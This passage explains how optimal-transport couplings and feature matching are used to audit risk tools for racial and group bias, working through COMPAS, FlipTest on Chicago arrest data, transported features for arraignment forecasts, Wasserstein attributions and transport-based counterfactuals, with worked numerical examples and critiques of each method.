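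This is good evidence that the certificate protects against sampling error, because the samples came from the same data set that supplied the true gap. It is weaker evidence about a change of population, such as a lender's move to a new region. The sample does not show how large δ must be to cover such a move. The ball also contains only populations with the same mix of groups and outcomes as the sample, because changing a person's group or outcome counts as an infinite distance. If a county's arrest rates changed, its new population would lie outside the ball for any δ, and the certificate would no longer apply.

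## What the coupling shows about individuals, subgroups and inputs

In the COMPAS coupling, every Black defendant with a score of 4 has a white counterpart with a score of 2. The coupling uses only the scores, so counterparts may not be similar in other ways. A 20-year-old with no record and a 45-year-old with a long one can be counterparts if they hold similar ranks in their groups. To compare similar people, an auditor has to match them on features such as age and prior arrests, and then compare their scores.

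### Matching on scores or on features

The two methods can produce different pairs even with four people:

| Person | Group | Age | Prior arrests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Q | 1 | 45 | 6 | 4 |
| R | 2 | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| S | 2 | 44 | 5 | 5 |

Matching in order of score pairs Q with R and P with S. The scores in each pair differ by one point, so W_1 is 1. Matching on features pairs P with R and Q with S. P scores three points more than R, and Q scores one point less than S, so the average absolute difference is 2. Only the feature matching shows that the tool gives very different scores to P and R, two young people with almost no record.

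The average score difference within matched pairs cannot be smaller than W_1, because any matching of people is a coupling of their scores. Kim and colleagues call this average "matched demographic parity" and prove the bound.

### Two models of the same defendants

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues used a coupling to look for racial bias in COMPAS, but they compared two predictors rather than two groups' scores. They fitted one logistic regression to predict re-arrest from criminal history and another to predict the COMPAS risk label from the same information. They applied both to the same defendants and coupled the two sets of predicted probabilities. If both models ranked the defendants identically, with no ties, matching by rank would pair each defendant with themselves.

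They report that 48.3 percent of high-risk Black defendants had low-risk white counterparts, and that 43.8 percent of low-risk white defendants had high-risk Black counterparts. They conclude that high-risk Black defendants often have criminal histories similar to those of low-risk white defendants, which fits ProPublica's account.

A random matching would give roughly 27 percent, rather than 48.3 percent, because low-scoring white defendants make up 27 percent of the Black and white defendants in the decile table. The excess is substantial, but race need not explain all of it. COMPAS draws on much more than criminal history, so two people with the same record can get different labels for reasons that neither regression includes. The paper's cost table uses plain distances, which can allow more than one optimal coupling, so the percentages may also depend on which one the software returns.

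Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also give each person an individual bias score:

*u*(*a*) = Σ_b *P*(*b* | *a*) × *d*(*a*, *b*)

*P*(*b* | *a*) is the share of person *a*'s match that goes to person *b*, and *d*(*a*, *b*) measures how different their features are. A person has a high bias score if the coupling matches them with people unlike themselves. A group's bias is the sum of its members' scores. It was 5.88 percent higher for high-risk than for low-risk Black defendants, and 4.92 percent higher for low-risk than for high-risk white defendants.

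An auditor who uses the measure should compare averages rather than sums, because a sum depends on how many people are in the group. The decile table has 1,829 Black defendants above a cutoff of 4 and 1,346 at or below it, so the high-risk total would be 36 percent larger than the low-risk total even if both groups had the same average.

The bias scores also depend on the choice of *d*, which Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues leave to the user. Suppose one defendant's counterpart is ten years older with the same number of arrests, and another's is the same age with four more arrests. If one arrest counts as much as one year of age, the first defendant has the larger bias score, 10 against 4. If one arrest counts as much as five years, the second defendant has the larger score, 20 against 10.

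A person who resembles nobody will have a high score under any coupling. To separate such outliers from people with poor matches, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues divide each score by its maximum possible value, the distance to the most different person available.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues applied the same approach to German loan applicants, matching people a model labelled bad credit risks with people it labelled good ones. About 70 percent of men under 25 with a bad label were matched with men aged 25 or over, as were 66 percent of women under 25 and 63 percent of older women. The researchers take this as evidence that the model favours older men. But a coupling has to use everyone with a good label, so the overall percentage of applicants with a bad label who are matched with older men must equal older men's share of the good labels. If that share is about two thirds, the figures are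 close to what random matching would give.

### FlipTest

In FlipTest, a method by Black and colleagues, the auditor maps each person in one group to a person in the other with similar features, runs the tool on both, and counts a flip when the decisions differ. Black and colleagues measure similarity by adding up the differences across all features and squaring the total.

They tried the method on Chicago's Strategic Subject List, arrest data that the city collected to identify people likely to commit or suffer violent crime. Earlier research had found little bias in models trained on these data, so they built a biased model on purpose. It marks someone as high risk when

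25 × narcotics arrests − 53 × age > 65

with both features measured in standard deviations from their averages. Narcotics arrests are correlated with race in these data and arguably say less about violence than arrests for violent offences do. Someone with an average number of them is high risk only if at least 1.23 standard deviations younger than average. Each additional standard deviation of narcotics arrests raises that age limit by almost half a standard deviation.

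The model marked 3,683 Black subjects as high risk, and 1,290 of them (35 percent) became low risk when mapped to white counterparts. Of the 37,877 Black subjects marked low risk, only 4 became high risk. Those who changed from high to low risk tended to be younger than other Black subjects and to have more narcotics arrests.

The imbalance between 1,290 and 4 looks like a product of the careful matching, but any matching would show it. Suppose the groups are the same size and the map is exact and one-to-one. Replacing everyone with their counterpart must turn one group's number of high-risk people into the other's, so

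flips from high to low − flips from low to high = difference in the number of high-risk people

Black and colleagues prove that equal numbers of people flip in each direction exactly when the groups have equal selection rates. This holds even for a random matching. The choice of matching affects only how many people flip in total and who they are.

That extra information is useful when selection rates are nearly equal, as at Blue College. In a simulated hiring example, a model trained to equalise hiring rates using work experience and hair length hired 30 percent of 10,000 women and 27 percent of 10,000 men. FlipTest identified 1,215 women whom the model hired although it rejected their male counterparts, and 715 whom it rejected although it hired their male counterparts. The women in the first group tended to have long hair, and those in the second short hair. Matching in order of score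 would have produced only about 300 flips, all in the same direction, and would not have revealed this pattern.

The net number of flips in this example is 500. A gap of three percentage points among 10,000 people should give about 300, and no more than 400 with rounding. The numbers differ because FlipTest uses an approximate map. A neural network generates an artificial counterpart for each person, and these counterparts do not reproduce the men's distribution exactly.

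Black and colleagues preferred the approximation because exact matches change greatly from one sample to another. They drew two samples of 500 from the same bell-curve distribution, kept one person fixed and redrew everyone else 100 times. Since both groups came from the same distribution, the person's counterpart should have had nearly the same features each time. The counterpart chosen by exact matching varied much more than the one produced by the network. For an unusual person, the exact counterpart was also too close to the average, and the gap grew as they added features. An exact matching can use only the people who happen to be in the sample, and few of them resemble someone unusual.

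This is a good reason to distrust individual pairs from an exact matching on several features. It is weaker evidence for the network, because any method that tends to leave people unchanged will do well in this experiment, and leaving people unchanged is incorrect when the groups differ.

FlipTest can also compare people with the same outcome. In Chicago, Black and colleagues split subjects by whether the city's own risk score was above 345, so the outcome here is another prediction, not actual violence. Among Black subjects above 345, 216 of the 1,568 whom the biased model marked high risk became low risk when mapped to white counterparts, and 102 of the 3,767 marked low risk became high risk. Only 629 white subjects scored above 345, and all were quite young, so the map had to pair some older Black subjects with younger white ones. The 102 changes to high risk are therefore not evidence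 that the model favours Black subjects.

Even a perfect map depends on a judgment about which differences between groups to remove. Black and colleagues simulated two groups whose only feature was prior arrests, with an average of three per person in the first group and one in the second. Transport matched people with two to four arrests in the first group to people with one arrest in the second. The model mostly marked people with two or more arrests as high risk, which produced 2,572 flips among 10,000 people. Comparing people with the same number of arrests would have found no flips, because the model ignored group membership. Black and colleagues accept that this comparison is reasonable if arrests are a strong indicator of risk. Transport is more appropriate if the difference in arrests results from unfair treatment.

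### Giving one group the other's records

Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments*, use feature matching to change forecasts rather than to audit them. Their data cover 300,000 people at arraignment in a large American city. They trained a model only on white offenders to forecast arrest for a violent crime within 21 months of release, using 21 features such as age and prior arrests for serious crimes. In training, they weighted a missed violent offender as eight times worse than a false alarm, so the model forecasts far more violence than occurs.

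The model forecast a violent arrest for 28 percent of white offenders and 41 percent of Black offenders. The actual rates were 7.5 and 11 percent. Since the training data included no records of Black offenders, Berk and colleagues attribute the gap in forecasts to differences in the features.

They then used transport to replace Black offenders' features with those of white counterparts. In their illustration, an 18-year-old with three prior robbery arrests and a first arrest at 14 might get the features of a 20-year-old with one prior robbery arrest and a first arrest at 16. Because computer memory ran out at 5,000 cases, they transported 4,000. For new defendants, they trained a random forest to predict the transported features from the original ones, a step they call smoothing.

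They report the results as prediction sets, which list every outcome the model can't rule out at a chosen confidence level, here 95 percent:

| Prediction set | White offenders | Black offenders, transported | Black offenders, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violent arrest | 58% | 58% | 54% |
| Violent arrest | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Either | 39% | 39% | 43% |

The match between the first two columns mainly confirms that the software worked. When both samples contain 4,000 people, an exact transport gives each Black offender one white offender's record. The two sets of records are then identical, and so are the forecasts of any model that uses them. The smoothed column is a better guide to practice, and it shows a remaining gap of four percentage points. Berk and colleagues say that the results might not match as closely on new data.

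Equal forecasts also have a drawback that the table does not show. Before transport, the forecast rate was about 3.7 times the actual rate in both groups. If transport lowers the forecast rate for Black offenders to 28 percent while 11 percent are still arrested, the ratio falls to about 2.5. The tool then understates Black offenders' risk of arrest relative to white offenders'. This makes the tool less accurate if the difference in arrests comes from conduct, but it is an improvement if the difference comes from policing.

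Berk and colleagues accept that their data cannot settle this. They want to compare the forecasts with what would have happened if the justice system had treated Black offenders like white ones, but nobody observes that. They therefore claim only that the forecasts are equal, and make no claim about error rates under fair treatment or about whether any individual is treated fairly. They argue that white offenders lose nothing, because their forecasts stay the same, while Black offenders as a group may gain.

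### Attributing the distance to inputs

A coupling of scores shows how far apart two groups are but not which inputs separate them. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models*, by Miroshnikov and colleagues, measures a distance for each input. The auditor first uses a standard explanation method to calculate how much an input contributes to each person's score. The W_1 distance between the two groups' contributions is the input's share of the disparity, called its bias explanation.

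Suppose a score is the sum of points for prior arrests and points for age, and everyone in a group gets the same points:

| | Arrest points | Age points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| W_1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The distances for the two inputs add up to 3, although the scores are only one point apart. Arrests raise group 1's scores relative to group 2's, while age lowers them, and W_1 ignores direction. Miroshnikov and colleagues therefore split each input's distance by direction, as they do for the score itself.

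Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among players, give contributions that add up to the total. The method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the distance, and averages the changes over all possible orders. If arrests come first, they add 2 and age then subtracts 1. If age comes first, it adds 1 and arrests then add nothing. The averages are 1 for arrests and 0 for age, which add up to the correct total of 1. However, an average of 0 doesn't show that age works against group 2, so the split by direction is still necessary.

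The effects of correlated inputs are harder to separate. If a model uses narcotics arrests but not age, and younger people have more such arrests, some explanation methods give age no credit, which suits an auditor who wants to know what the formula uses. Other methods credit age for what it reveals about arrests, and these suit an auditor looking for features that stand in for others. Both require running the model on altered inputs, which outsiders can't do with COMPAS.

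FlipTest gives a simpler summary. For the people who flip, it ranks features by how much they differ on average from those of their counterparts, and by how consistently they differ. In the main Chicago test, Black and colleagues had built in a bias involving narcotics arrests, and that feature came first in both rankings. The rankings can still mislead, because a feature the model never uses may differ just as much if it is correlated with one it does use. Black and colleagues treat them as a starting point for examining the model more closely.

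### Are matched people counterfactuals?

With the scores alone, the COMPAS coupling cannot show that a white defendant with a score of 2 would have scored 4 if Black. That is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened to the same person in different circumstances.

Suppose a hidden factor *U*, such as family background, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. The score equals *U* in one group and 1 − *U* in the other. The two score distributions are identical, so the distance is zero and transport matches everyone with a person who has the same score. But someone with a score of 0.9 would have scored 0.1 in the other group. We could not detect this from any amount of data on scores, because the distributions would look the same if group membership had no effect.

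De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, prove that matches on features are causal counterfactuals under certain conditions. They assume that causes never run in a circle, that transport minimises squared distance, and that the following also hold:

- Group membership shares no hidden cause with the features, and none of the features affects it.
- Within a group, each combination of features can come from only one combination of hidden factors.
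- The features have densities and finite variances.
- The true effect of changing group is the gradient of a convex function. With a single feature, this means that the change keeps people in order.

The last condition holds in a linear model where changing group shifts everyone's features by the same amount. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for normally distributed data in which the groups may also differ in spread, if the same linear relations connect the features in both groups.

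De Lara and colleagues also give a simple case in which the method fails. Changing group leaves a person's first feature *x*_1 unchanged and adds *x*_1² to the second, so someone with features 2 and 1 would have 2 and 5. This change is not a gradient, because a gradient would require the effect of the first feature on the new second feature (2*x*_1) to equal the effect of the second feature on the new first one (zero). Transport would reproduce the other group's distribution exactly but get individuals wrong, because it would change the first feature too.

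De Lara and colleagues think the condition on group membership holds in almost all fairness problems, because a person's age or test results do not cause their race. This is doubtful for data on arrested people. If police arrest Black people for less serious conduct, race and seriousness of conduct will be related among those arrested, even if they are unrelated in the population. The condition rules out this kind of hidden link.

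In sequential transport, the method of Fernandes Machado and colleagues, the auditor makes the causal assumptions explicit by drawing a graph of which features affect which. The auditor then transports one feature at a time, starting with those that no other feature affects. Each later feature is moved to the same rank in the other group, among people who share the values already assigned to its causes.

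The counterfactual prediction depends on the assumed causal graph. In one example, a simulated person with two features has a predicted probability of 18.2 percent. Changing only the group label lowers the prediction to 7.6 percent. Changing the features as well raises it to 61.4 percent if the first feature affects the second, and to 56.3 percent if the second affects the first. Ordinary transport, which needs no graph, gives 56.5 percent, and the data do not determine which answer is right.

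Supporters of transport point out that it often agrees with causal models. Black and colleagues mapped Black students to white counterparts in American law school data. They found 835 flips with transport and 811 with a causal model, and neither method produced any flips in the other direction. Fernandes Machado and colleagues compared three methods on similar data. For a model that uses race, the average difference between Black students' predictions and those of their counterparts was 0.381, 0.373 and 0.372.

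This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two methods could produce the same average difference and the same number of flips yet give different results for every individual. If a method's counterparts have the same distribution as white students, the average difference must equal the gap between the two groups' average predictions, however the method pairs people. Likewise, when all flips go in one direction, their number must equal the difference in selection counts.

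Tied scores also make it unclear which individuals are counterparts. De Lara and colleagues handle discrete features by allowing each person several counterparts with different probabilities. Similarly, the white defendants with a COMPAS score of 1 have counterparts who score 1, 2 or 3, but the scores don't determine which of the Black defendants at those scores are the counterparts. Kim and colleagues assume there are no ties when they match people by score, so their result does not cover the ten COMPAS deciles.

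The freedom to choose a matching can also hide discrimination. Suppose a tool marks the young half of one group and the old half of the other as high risk. Selection rates are equal, and an auditor could match the young in one group with the old in the other and find that every pair gets the same decision. If the auditor matched people of similar ages instead, the two people in every pair would get different decisions. De Lara and colleagues prove that any yes-or-no tool with equal selection rates passes such a test under some coupling, and they warn that companies could exploit this. Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. Passing such a test is therefore no evidence of fairness beyond equal selection rates unless there are independent reasons for the matching.

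As a partial safeguard, Kim and colleagues suggest choosing, among models that are about equally fair between groups, the one that gives similar scores to people with similar features across groups. They prove that this also limits the gap between the two groups' scores within a subgroup, such as people over 60, if small changes in features cause only small changes in the score and the subgroup's members are similar across the two groups. In the example with the young and the old, the large age differences within pairs would expose the problem.

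This safeguard still depends on how the auditor measures similarity, so the auditor should choose the features and their weights before running the tool. Repeating the matching with other reasonable weights and new samples shows which flips depend on the weights or the sample. A pattern that persists, such as the one among short-haired women in the hiring example, is much better evidence than any single pair.
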